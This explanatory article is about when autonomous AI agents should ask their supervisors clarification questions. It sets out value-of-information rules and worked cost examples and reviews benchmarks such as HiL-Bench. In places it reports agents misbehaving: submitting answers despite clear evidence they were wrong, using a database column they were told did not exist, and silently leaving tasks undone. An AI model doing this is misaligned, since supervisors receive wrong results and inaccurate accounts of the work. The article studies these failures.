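# The costs of repeated clarification questions from autonomous agents

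## What a clarification question is and who pays for it

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that carries out a multi-step task, such as migrating a database, planning a trip or inspecting a pipeline, with little human direction. Its supervisor is the person who delegated the task or who answers for the result. Instructions rarely cover everything that comes up in a long task, so the agent eventually reaches a point where it does not know what the supervisor wants. It can then ask a clarification question, which is a request for the missing information, or decide for itself and carry on. Asking prevents some wrong guesses but takes the supervisor's time, and an agent that asks about everything returns much of its work to the supervisor.

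How much an agent asks depends partly on its designers. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from ability. A very able agent that must consult someone before every action has little autonomy. Their "user" may be another AI agent, but interruption and fatigue are burdens on people, and "supervisor" here always means a person.

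A task is underspecified when its instructions leave open something that the supervisor cares about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts these gaps into four kinds, taken from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with parts of the instructions removed. For example, a request for a sales summary may leave open whether the supervisor wants a table or a slide deck (the goal), which database holds the figures (the input), which customers the company must legally exclude (a constraint), and what counts as an "active" customer at the company (the context). Some gaps make the task fail, some lead to a valid result that the supervisor did not intend, and some are harmless because the agent succeeds anyway.

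A gap is therefore an open point only if the supervisor would care how the agent fills it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a usable test in its instructions to agents. The agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and the middle of the scale means that the user probably has a preference but did not state it, so the agent would be guessing. If any valid option would satisfy the user, the agent has no reason to ask.

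### Questions, permissions, handovers and notices

Agents also write to their supervisors to ask permission for an action they have already chosen. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about when an agent should check with its user, distinguishes these requests from clarification questions. "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" asks for a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" asks for consent. An agent may need consent even when it knows every fact. If a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", the agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days. It should get consent before deleting the thumbnail permanently, even though the instruction is the same.

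Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish between a user who acts as a consultant and one who acts as an approver. The consultant's agent may ask what a report should be like before writing it. The approver's agent chooses a bulleted document itself and asks only for confirmation.

In a handover of control, the user takes over the work itself. In the collaborative arrangement that Feng and colleagues describe, a user who sees the agent looping endlessly on a literature search can step in and finish the search. The rest of the job may take the user hours. A notification, by contrast, needs no reply. Anthropic's coding agent has separate alerts for when an agent needs approval, when a background session is waiting for input, and when a session has finished or failed. The last may still distract whoever reads it, but no work is held up waiting for an answer.

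The wording of a message often does not show whether it is a clarification question. Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to "move the customer records to the new table and tidy up", and the agent asks, "Shall I delete the old table?" This is a clarification question, because some people keep the old table as a backup and others want it gone, and the agent does not know which the supervisor prefers. If the instruction had ended with "and then delete the old table", the agent would know what the supervisor wants. It would be asking only because the deletion is final, so the same question would be a permission request.

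Fuller instructions would have made the clarification question unnecessary, but the agent would still have had to ask permission. Another way to tell the two apart is to consider a safer action. If the agent can rename the old table and leave the data in place, the supervisor can reverse the step, which removes most of the reason to ask for consent. The agent still doesn't know whether the supervisor wants the table, but a wrong guess is now easy to undo.

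A third test is to answer the question with a bare "yes", which Pochampally tried with agents working on tasks with simulated tools. Whenever an agent stopped to ask something, it received the same approval, whatever the question. Agents went on to act after 117 of 120 simple permission questions. They acted in 75.0% of cases where the question mixed permission with a request for information, 65.0% where it offered an alternative, and 33.3% where it concerned timing. A "yes" to "Shall I delete the old table, or archive it first?" does not tell the agent which to do. The 75.0% probably overstates how well "yes" worked for the mixed questions, because it counts agents that went ahead whether or not they had the information they asked for.

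People also find the distinction hard to make. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios and agreed more on whether the agent should act at all (0.543 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on which of four responses was right (0.437). The panel was small, but the result is plausible because it is easier to sense that an agent should stop than to say why.

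The distinction between permission requests and clarification questions matters mostly for the remedy. A supervisor can prevent permission requests by approving a class of actions in advance, and clarification questions by providing better instructions or records that the agent can search. For a similar reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The distinction matters much less for the supervisor's working day. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts clarifications, confirmations and suggestions that call for a response as interruptions, and exempts only exchanges that the rules of the task require, such as proof of identity. In Anthropic's software kit for agent developers, clarifying questions and requests to use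 a tool pass through the same function, and both halt the agent until a reply arrives.

### What a question costs, and what a wrong guess costs

The most visible cost is the time the supervisor spends reading the question, understanding it, thinking and replying. This time varies a great deal between questions. Zhang and colleagues describe two shopping assistants that each ask one question. The first asks a customer to confirm the only order the customer has, which is avoidable. The second proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve. Their measure of cost assigns one unit to any question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if its answer was not worth having. Human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, which a simple count could not tell apart. Excluding the comparisons they called a tie, they agreed with the measure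 in 75% of cases about which conversation had taken more effort.

A supervisor who is interrupted in the middle of other work spends time answering the question and then more time getting back into that work. This second period, called the resumption lag, can be longer than the time spent answering. Psychologists have measured it in laboratories and offices.

Meanwhile the agent may be idle. A blocking question is one that stops the agent until it has an answer, and Anthropic's kit lets such a question stay open indefinitely. The developer can shut the program down in the meantime and resume later from a saved session, which saves computing but doesn't shorten the delay. If a question arrives just after the supervisor has gone home, the work can be held up overnight. The delay affects whoever needs the result, who may be a customer or a colleague and may never see the question.

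Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, keep these items separate in a mathematical model. For a single task, the cost that the agent should minimise is the expected value of

wC + cS + κQ + ηH

Here C is the number of periods until the task is complete, and w is the cost of each period of delay. S is the number of times the agent searches its records for the missing fact, and c is the cost of each search. Q is the number of questions the agent submits, each with an interruption cost κ, and H is the number of answers the supervisor gives, each with an answering cost η. If the agent finds the fact itself while the question is still waiting, it can withdraw the question and save η but not κ, because the notification has already interrupted someone. An agent that can work on other parts of the task may lose no time while it waits.

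This sum leaves out the possibility that people who answer many requests come to answer them with less care. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping by users who have become inattentive, and in *Let the Agent Do It?*, how closely practitioners watched their agents depended partly on time and fatigue. Any harm affects the answers to later questions, perhaps from a different agent, so it isn't counted against the earlier questions that helped to cause it. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, and Zhang and colleagues add up their charges question by question, so neither accounts for earlier questions making later answers worse.

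Asking too many questions can also hurt the agent's own work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks with a simulated user, performance often levelled off or fell as the agent asked more questions, because irrelevant or unusable answers entered the material it worked from.

These costs can differ greatly for the same question, depending on who receives it and when. One experiment in *LHAW* makes this explicit by describing the user to the agent in three ways: as someone in a live session waiting to be asked, as someone busy with other tasks but available, and as an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

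An agent that guesses instead of asking can waste work. Gulati and colleagues imagine an agent that has to produce a quarterly report and takes 30 actions on the wrong table before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have prevented this. The damage grows with the number of later steps that depend on the mistake, and some of those steps, such as sending a message to a customer, cannot be undone. Wrong guesses also tend to take up the supervisor's attention, because somebody has to notice the error and explain it.

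An agent that does not ask may fail silently instead of guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for running software systems, found that agents that stopped almost never refused outright. They either asked a question or left the task undone without asking. This silence spares the supervisor an interruption but can be worse than either asking or guessing.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of a clarification as the expected loss without it minus the cost of asking. This is a starting point for a rule about when to ask, but it assumes that the answer removes the whole loss, which is true only if the supervisor answers correctly and the agent properly uses the answer.

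### Why costs do not simply add up

If one question takes five minutes, ten may take less than fifty because several can share one interruption. Anthropic's question tool accepts up to four questions in a single call, each with two to four suggested answers. A supervisor who receives four questions together still has to answer them all, but interrupts other work only once. An earlier answer may also settle a later question if the agent retains it.

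Clarification questions may cause longer delays when several agents have to wait for the same person. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that pause at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Whichever question the supervisor takes first delays the other. If every answer takes two minutes and three agents ask at once, the second agent waits two minutes for its turn and the third waits four, a total of six minutes. With six agents, the waits are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes, so doubling the number of questions increases the total wait fivefold, to 30 minutes.

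Habituation, the wearing down of attention, has a similar effect. A careless answer from the supervisor can do as much harm as a wrong guess by the agent, and the supervisor has also been interrupted.

### A coding task with 20 open points

We can compare ways of asking using invented but plausible numbers. An agent has a coding task with 20 open points. At 15 of them, such as the format of a date in a log file, the usual convention is a good guide, and the agent would guess right with probability 0.95. At the other 5, such as whether to keep the invoices of a customer who has closed an account, that probability is only 0.7. Each wrong guess leads to 60 minutes of rework. The supervisor needs 2 minutes to answer each question, plus 3 minutes to resume other work if the question arrives alone. When several questions arrive together, the supervisor spends those 3 minutes only once.

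The example treats a minute of rework and a minute of the supervisor's attention as equally valuable, which a busy supervisor might dispute. It assumes every answer is correct and every wrong guess can be fixed, and it doesn't count the agent's idle time. It also assumes the agent can tell which 5 points are doubtful, which is difficult for a real agent.

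## When an answer is worth the cost of asking

An answer is only worth something if it could change what the agent does. One of the 5 doubtful points in the coding task is whether to keep the invoices of a customer who has closed an account. The agent estimates a 70% chance that the supervisor wants to keep them. If it keeps them without asking, it has a 30% chance of causing 60 minutes of rework, an average loss of 18 minutes. A correct answer would prevent that loss, so it is worth 18 minutes, and asking takes only 5.

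The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from having an answer before acting. Gulati and colleagues trace the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

### A rule for two readings

Suppose an instruction has two possible readings and the agent's best guess is right with probability p. A wrong guess causes a loss L, and a question costs C in the same units. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs C and, if the answer is correct, nothing more. The agent should therefore ask when

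(1 − p)L > C

or, after dividing by L and rearranging, when p < 1 − C/L. In the coding task C is 5 minutes and L is 60, so the cut-off is 1 − 5/60, or about 0.917. The agent should ask at the 5 points where p is 0.7 and guess at the 15 safe points, where p is 0.95.

An agent that never asks loses an average of 15 × 0.05 × 60 = 45 minutes at the safe points and 5 × 0.3 × 60 = 90 minutes at the doubtful ones, for a total of 135 minutes. An agent that always asks causes no rework but takes 20 × 5 = 100 minutes of the supervisor's time. If it asks only at the doubtful points, the questions take 25 minutes and the safe points still cause an average of 45 minutes of rework, for a total of 70 minutes.

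An answer is worth 18 minutes at a doubtful point and 3 minutes at a safe one, so the agent should ask only at doubtful points if each question takes between 3 and 18 minutes. If delays to the agent's work raised that time to 20 minutes, it should guess at every point. If questions shared an interruption and each took less than 3 minutes, it should ask about everything.

The formula assumes that both possible mistakes would take equally long to fix, which is often false. Suppose the agent thinks, again with probability 0.7, that the supervisor wants the invoices deleted. Reconstructing them after a wrong deletion would take 600 minutes, and deleting them later would take 10. Deleting them now would waste 0.3 × 600 = 180 minutes on average, while keeping them would waste 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent should therefore keep the invoices even though the supervisor probably wants them gone. An answer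 would save 7 minutes on average, not 180, because its value is always measured against the best the agent could do without it. Many questions are therefore not worth asking when the agent has a safe fallback.

An answer is also worth less when the user can easily correct the agent's mistakes. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that also estimates what it would learn by acting first and letting the user correct it. In a question-answering test that allowed such corrections, the agent often estimated that a question would add nothing. In household planning tasks, which did not allow them, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarification questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

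### Why uncertainty is not enough

*CLAIM* (2026), a method for clarifying the questions put to a language model, selects the clarification that most reduces the entropy of the possible answers. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possibilities, but not how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that asks wherever it is most uncertain may therefore ask when a mistake would do little harm.

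For example, an agent may have no idea which of ten names the supervisor would give a temporary folder. That uncertainty has 3.3 bits of entropy, compared with 0.88 bits for the choice between keeping and deleting the invoices. Asking about the folder would remove more uncertainty, but the folder's name doesn't matter. Entropy is a more sensible guide in *CLAIM*'s setting, where the system only has to give the right answer and no later action depends on it.

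*Act or Clarify?* (2026), a model of how uncertainty and cost affect communication, uses expected regret instead. Expected regret is how much worse, on average, it is to act now than to act with all uncertainty removed. For two readings, it equals the (1 − p)L above. In the model, a speaker becomes gradually more likely to ask as expected regret rises, rather than switching abruptly from guessing to asking.

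The agent may also be able to look the answer up. Wang and colleagues give the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures as

q(k) = rα(1 − α)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − α)^k)

where r is the initial probability that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. If r is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure the probability falls to 0.21, and after two to 0.14, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. An agent with nothing else to do can therefore decide between searching and asking by counting its failed searches. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, since the supervisor can reply while it gets on with that work.

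### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to a program that could also do nothing. The program, LookOut, read an email the user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then left the user alone, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment without asking.

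Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user has the goal G, then the expected utility of taking the action A is

p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, not G)

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

p · u(not A, G) + (1 − p) · u(not A, not G)

As p, the probability that the user wants the action, rises, the expected utility of acting increases and that of doing nothing decreases. The two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. Asking the user has its own utilities, so adding it as an option replaces the single threshold with two, one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting.

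Suppose, for example, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants help and 1 if not. Asking always leads to the right result, but it bothers the user, so it is worth 0.8. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utilities of acting, doing nothing and asking are p, 1 − p and 0.8. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. For a busier user, a question might be worth only 0.6, and the program should then ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

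The upper threshold is the same as the rule for two readings, with L equal to 1 and C equal to 0.2. The lower threshold matters less when a supervisor has delegated a task, because doing nothing leaves the task undone. It still applies to optional extras, such as tidying a file the instructions didn't mention.

Horvitz also looked for ways to make questions and wrong guesses less disruptive. If a user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited a while, apologised and disappeared, so a busy user did not have to reply. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. This worked because LookOut's users were at the screen and could finish the job in seconds. The supervisor of an agent that works alone for hours may not see a vague result until much later.

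### Estimating the value of a question

LookOut had to weigh only one possible goal, but a language-model agent may have to consider many goals and many questions, with no probabilities specified for it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the language model estimate those probabilities.

The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. The agent calculates the expected utility of each available action and notes the highest, V(b), where b stands for its current beliefs. For each candidate question q, the model then predicts how likely each answer y is and re-estimates its beliefs as if it had received that answer. The value of the question is

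Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

or the average utility of the best action after an answer, minus the utility of the best action now. The agent subtracts a fixed charge c, asks the question with the highest net value, and repeats the calculation after the reply. When no question has a positive net value, it acts. All questions are yes/no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of possible answers small.

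Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- identifying one of 100 animals, worth 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient chats, worth 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices
- buying a product in a simulated shop after the researchers had removed details from the request

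They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

With GPT-4.1 and a charge of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the animal and medical tasks combined, and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. (The published scores are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum would be 20.) A fixed plan of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored slightly higher, at 14.40. When the charge rose to 0.05, that plan's score fell to 6.00, while the method scored 9.07 without adjustment. On flights, the method scored 0.35 after about 1.5 questions, and the best fixed plans scored 0.32 after three or four.

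One worked example shows how the method adjusts the number of questions to the stakes. In an animal guessing game, it stopped after 8 questions, when the model was only 55% confident, and guessed correctly. A 90% confidence threshold would have continued to the 17th question. In a medical case, the same threshold would have stopped at a wrong diagnosis. The method kept asking, and the diagnosis had changed by the 13th question. The researchers chose this example, so it shows how the method works but not how often it helps.

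Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which seems generous. In the shopping task with GPT-4.1 and a charge of 0.05, buying straight away scored 0.54 and the method scored 0.52. With Gemini, the method led the best alternative on the combined game by 1.36 at a charge of 0.05 but trailed it by 0.90 at a charge of 0.10. At 0.20 the method scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. In a second set of Gemini results for the same game, the method's lead at a charge of 0.05 was only 0.26.

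The negative score probably means that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. An agent with accurate probabilities can always decline to ask, so on average its questions should not leave it worse off than asking nothing. The method still looks better than a confidence threshold that someone has to retune for every task, but its results depend on how accurate its estimates are.

### Pricing questions about tool parameters

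Agents often act through tools, which are functions with parameters such as the date and destination of a flight. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses the list of possible values for each parameter to decide what to ask. Suppose a user asks an agent to call "Alex from work" and the contacts include two people called Alex, only one of whom has a work number. The agent doesn't need to ask which Alex the user means. But if the user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, the agent needs to ask which number to use.

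Suri and colleagues treat the possible values of a blank parameter as equally likely. If there are four, the agent has a 0.25 probability of picking the right one. A full answer raises that to 1, so the question is worth 0.75 on a scale where a correct call is worth 1. They call this the expected value of perfect information.

To discourage repetition, the method subtracts a penalty λ from a question's score for every earlier question about the same parameter, so the second question loses λ and the third loses 2λ. With λ set to 0.5, a second question must raise the probability of a correct call by more than 0.5 to have a positive score. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the probability the agent gives to its leading candidate.

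They tested the agent with simulated users on document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. With GPT-4o, it got 59.7% of tool calls entirely right on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest alternative, which also had the lists of parameters, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. In a smaller test with 70 requests of each type, raising the question penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18–27% and changed the measures of success by less than 3%, so most of the questions it removed were redundant.

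The penalty leaves out the supervisor's time, though. An agent with 20 blank parameters could ask 20 separate questions without penalty, however busy the supervisor was. This may be one reason the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete. Every wrong call also counts the same in the scoring, whether it sets the wrong font size or sells the wrong shares. Designers could fix both problems by adding the supervisor's time to the penalty and weighting each mistake by the loss it causes, but they would need to estimate the time and the losses.

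### When the assumptions fail

The totals for the coding task depend on accurate probabilities and correct answers. The table shows the average number of minutes lost when each assumption fails on its own.

| Policy | As assumed | Safe guesses right only 80% of the time | One answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 135 | 270 | 135 |
| Ask only at the 5 doubtful points | 70 | 205 | 100 |
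| Always ask | 100 | 100 | 220 |

An agent is calibrated if about 95% of the guesses it gives a probability of 0.95 turn out right. If the true rate of correct guesses at the 15 "safe" points is only 0.8, wrong guesses cause 15 × 0.2 × 60 = 180 minutes of rework, and selective asking takes 205 minutes in total. The agent should have asked about everything, but its own probabilities justified asking selectively. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated on animals and less so on diseases. An agent can also measure the wrong kind of confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* separates confidence in an action from uncertainty about the request, since an agent may know exactly how to delete a table without knowing whether the user wants it deleted.

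A defender of the rule can reply that errors in the agent's probabilities matter only when they cross the cut-off. If the doubtful guesses were right 50% or 90% of the time, the agent should still ask. In this example, an agent that is overconfident at the safe points loses 105 minutes more than one that asks about everything, whereas an agent that wrongly doubted its safe guesses would ask 15 unnecessary questions and lose only 30 minutes. This is a reason to lean towards asking when the probabilities are untested. A brief check won't show whether they are accurate, because an agent that is right 80% of the time gets three guesses out of three right about half the time. A longer record of guesses and corrections can, and developers can use it to set the cut-off.

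The agent isn't told L, the time a mistake would waste. Dong and colleagues set the stakes of their animal and medical tasks themselves, but a supervisor who makes a vague request won't specify them. Often, though, the agent needs only a rough estimate. At a doubtful point, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 5/0.3, or about 17 minutes. At a safe point, it is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 5/0.05, or 100 minutes. Any estimate between 17 and 100 minutes therefore leads to the same decisions as the assumed 60.

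If the estimate is close to a boundary, the agent can refine it before asking anyone. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention During Knowledge Acquisition* (posted online in 2013) applies the value of information to this decision too. In its example, an hour of further analysis is worth doing because it costs about $50 and removing the uncertainty is worth about $150. A coding agent might count the programs that read a table before deciding whether to ask about it.

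This reply is weaker for rare disasters. If a mistake would waste 6,000 minutes, the cut-off is above 0.999, and an agent would need a very large record of past guesses to show that they were that reliable. Asking about such actions every time is more sensible.

Supervisors misread questions and misremember facts. If one answer in ten is wrong and the agent follows them all, always asking loses 220 minutes, more than never asking does. At the safe points, the agent's own guess is more reliable than the supervisor's reply. When the two disagree there, the guess still has a 68% chance of being right, so an agent that weighed the evidence would keep its guess and had no need to ask.

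The rule can allow for this by valuing an answer at (1 − p − e)L, where e is the fraction of answers that are wrong but that the agent follows anyway. Asking at the doubtful points is then worthwhile until about 22% of answers are wrong. However, the adjustment requires an agent that can treat an answer as possibly wrong. Suri and colleagues' agent rules out every value that conflicts with an answer, and their penalty discourages a second question that might expose a mistake. The error rate e may also rise as the agent asks more often.

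**Judging questions one at a time.** Some answers are useful only together. Suppose an agent has to send renewal offers to 200 customers and doesn't know which of two currencies or which of two discounts the supervisor wants. All four combinations are equally likely. A wrong mailing would take 600 minutes to apologize for and correct. The agent can instead leave drafts for the supervisor to finish by hand, which takes 60 minutes.

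Without answers, sending the offers would lose 450 minutes on average, so the agent leaves drafts. With one answer, sending would still lose 300 minutes, so the agent still leaves drafts, and that answer alone saves no time. With both answers, it can send the offers correctly and save the 60 minutes. Asking both questions would take 10 minutes, but an agent that values each question separately finds that neither is worth 5 minutes and asks nothing.

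A later answer can be worth more than an earlier one, although Suri and colleagues argue that successive answers bring diminishing returns. Under their own score, an agent with two blank yes/no parameters has a 0.25 chance of making a correct call. The first answer raises that chance to 0.5 and the second raises it to 1, so the second answer adds twice as much as the first. In Dong and colleagues' medical example, too, the estimated value of a question fell from 0.6 to 0.34 and then rose to 2.15.

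*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (posted online in 2013) notes, in discussing dialogue systems, that an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of observations. Twenty open points give more than a million possible sets of questions, before counting the orders in which the agent could ask them. Most of these combinations don't matter. In the coding task, each point causes its own rework, so the agent can judge each question separately without losing anything. If one answer makes another question unnecessary, recalculating after each reply is enough. The agent needs to consider questions together only when they affect the same action. For the renewal offers, it can treat the currency and the discount as a single question with four possible answers, which is worth 60 minutes and takes at most 10.

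## How often current AI agents ask, and what the answers gain them

A rule for when to ask helps an agent only if it notices that its instructions are missing something. Researchers test this by giving agents tasks with missing information and recording what they ask about. An agent over-asks when it asks questions whose answers don't help enough to justify asking. This lowers its precision, the share of its questions that were worth asking. An agent under-asks when it leaves out worthwhile questions, which lowers its recall, the share of worthwhile questions that it asked.

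In the coding task with 20 open points, 5 are worth asking about. An agent that asks about all 20 has 100% recall and 25% precision. An agent that asks about only 4 of those 5 has 80% recall and 100% precision. With the earlier figures, the first agent loses 100 minutes and the second loses 83 on average.

### Hidden gaps in coding and database tasks

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, measured both proportions on 300 tasks, half changing real software and half writing SQL database queries. Human annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each task. The researchers call these gaps and conflicts blockers, and there are 1,131 in total. One request is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another concerns schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

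Each blocker has a single right answer that the agent can neither look up nor reasonably guess. The researchers kept a task only if models that could not ask solved it at most 5% of the time.

Most blockers in the database tasks appear only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of these blockers when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. A supervisor who told this agent to ask all its questions at the start would hear few of the important ones.

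When an agent asks something, a second language model compares the question with the list of blockers. It returns the missing fact if the question targets one of them, and otherwise the words "irrelevant question". The researchers combine precision P and recall R in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves 4 of 5 blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision. It scores 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 44%.

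The table shows the results for four models from early 2026. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full instructions | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, database | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% | 1.7 |
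| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 4.7 |

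The two GPT models mostly asked too few questions, with one or two per task when tasks had nearly four blockers on average. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and more than half of them were off target. On software tasks, 72% of Claude's questions were off target, and it left almost two thirds of the blockers unresolved.

Some agents failed to ask because they never doubted themselves. In one database task, the notes told GPT-5.4 that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, and it used the column anyway. Claude sometimes knew better. In 8 of 20 failed database runs that a language model classed as chasing the wrong goal or inventing facts, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, although it could have asked. (The 45% that Elfeki and colleagues highlight for this behaviour comes from runs in which it could not ask.)

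The fall from 91% to 38% makes Claude's asking look worse than it was, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent that finds each of four blockers with an independent probability of 0.62 finds all four in 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 38% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact match with Claude's result is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that an agent can ask about most blockers and fail most tasks.

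Elfeki and colleagues argue that models that are better at asking questions also solve more tasks. On the database tasks, the four models rank in the same order for asking and for success. On the software tasks, however, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 and solved the most tasks. Its many irrelevant questions lowered its precision, but the simulated person who answered them never got tired or annoyed.

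If the published averages count questions per attempt, Claude asked at least 12 questions for every database task it solved (4.5 questions divided by a success rate of 0.38). This is a minimum because 0.38 is the success rate for the best of three attempts, and the rate for single attempts cannot be higher. At the 5 minutes per question assumed in the coding task, a real supervisor would have spent about an hour answering these questions. For software tasks, the figure is at least 39 questions, or more than three hours. These totals include questions from failed attempts, which the supervisor would also have had to answer.

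Ask-F1 does not measure time, though. It treats five questions in one message the same as five separate interruptions, and if one question covers two blockers, the agent gets the answer to only one. The list of worthwhile questions is also fixed in advance, regardless of how much a question burdens the user. HiL-Bench has no equivalent of the safe points in the coding task because the annotators rejected any blocker with an obvious default, so it is better at exposing bad guesses than at showing when a guess would be good enough.

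Elfeki and colleagues report that training a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on this kind of task improved its asking and helped it solve more tasks, even in the domain it had not trained on.

### Newer models

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 27.67% of all tasks solved, while GPT-5.4 solved 9.33%. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. These scores are probably still percentages of tasks solved, though Scale Labs does not label them. If so, the best agent now does about as well by asking questions as the spring models did with full instructions, and the spring results are not a limit on what agents can do.

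The newer scores do not show how many questions the agents needed. An agent that asked about everything could solve many tasks and still score badly on Ask-F1. Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the benchmark, because anyone can download 200 of its 300 tasks.

Other evidence suggests that recent agents still choose their questions poorly. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator, standing in for the supervisor, knows facts missing from the request and the records. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan.

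The researchers used optimisation software instead of human judgement to decide which facts matter. For each fact, the software finds the plan with the best worst case when the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. If that plan could still be worse than necessary, the fact is relevant. They then paired relevant facts with "twins" of the same form that had no effect, like vehicle 2's return time.

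The models uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. They seem to have asked about the kinds of facts that often matter, without working out whether those facts mattered to this plan. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start.

The test's rules made asking harder than it has to be. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. A real dispatcher might well reply with the whole list, and a broad question could be the most efficient one available. The rule prevents an agent from getting every constraint without thinking, but it also rules out a sensible way to save the supervisor's time.

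Searching is not a reliable substitute for asking either. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* describes DiscoBench, a Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University benchmark of 211 mostly Chinese research tasks with 463 ambiguous points. Without a hint that the request might be ambiguous, the best of eleven models, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8% correctly. Repeated searching often did worse than guessing, which makes sense when only the user knows which of two people with the same description they meant.

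### What an answer is worth at different stages

Noticing missing information late can be almost as bad as not noticing it at all. To measure how quickly an answer loses its value, Gulati and colleagues prevented the agent from asking questions and sent it the missing fact at a chosen moment, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

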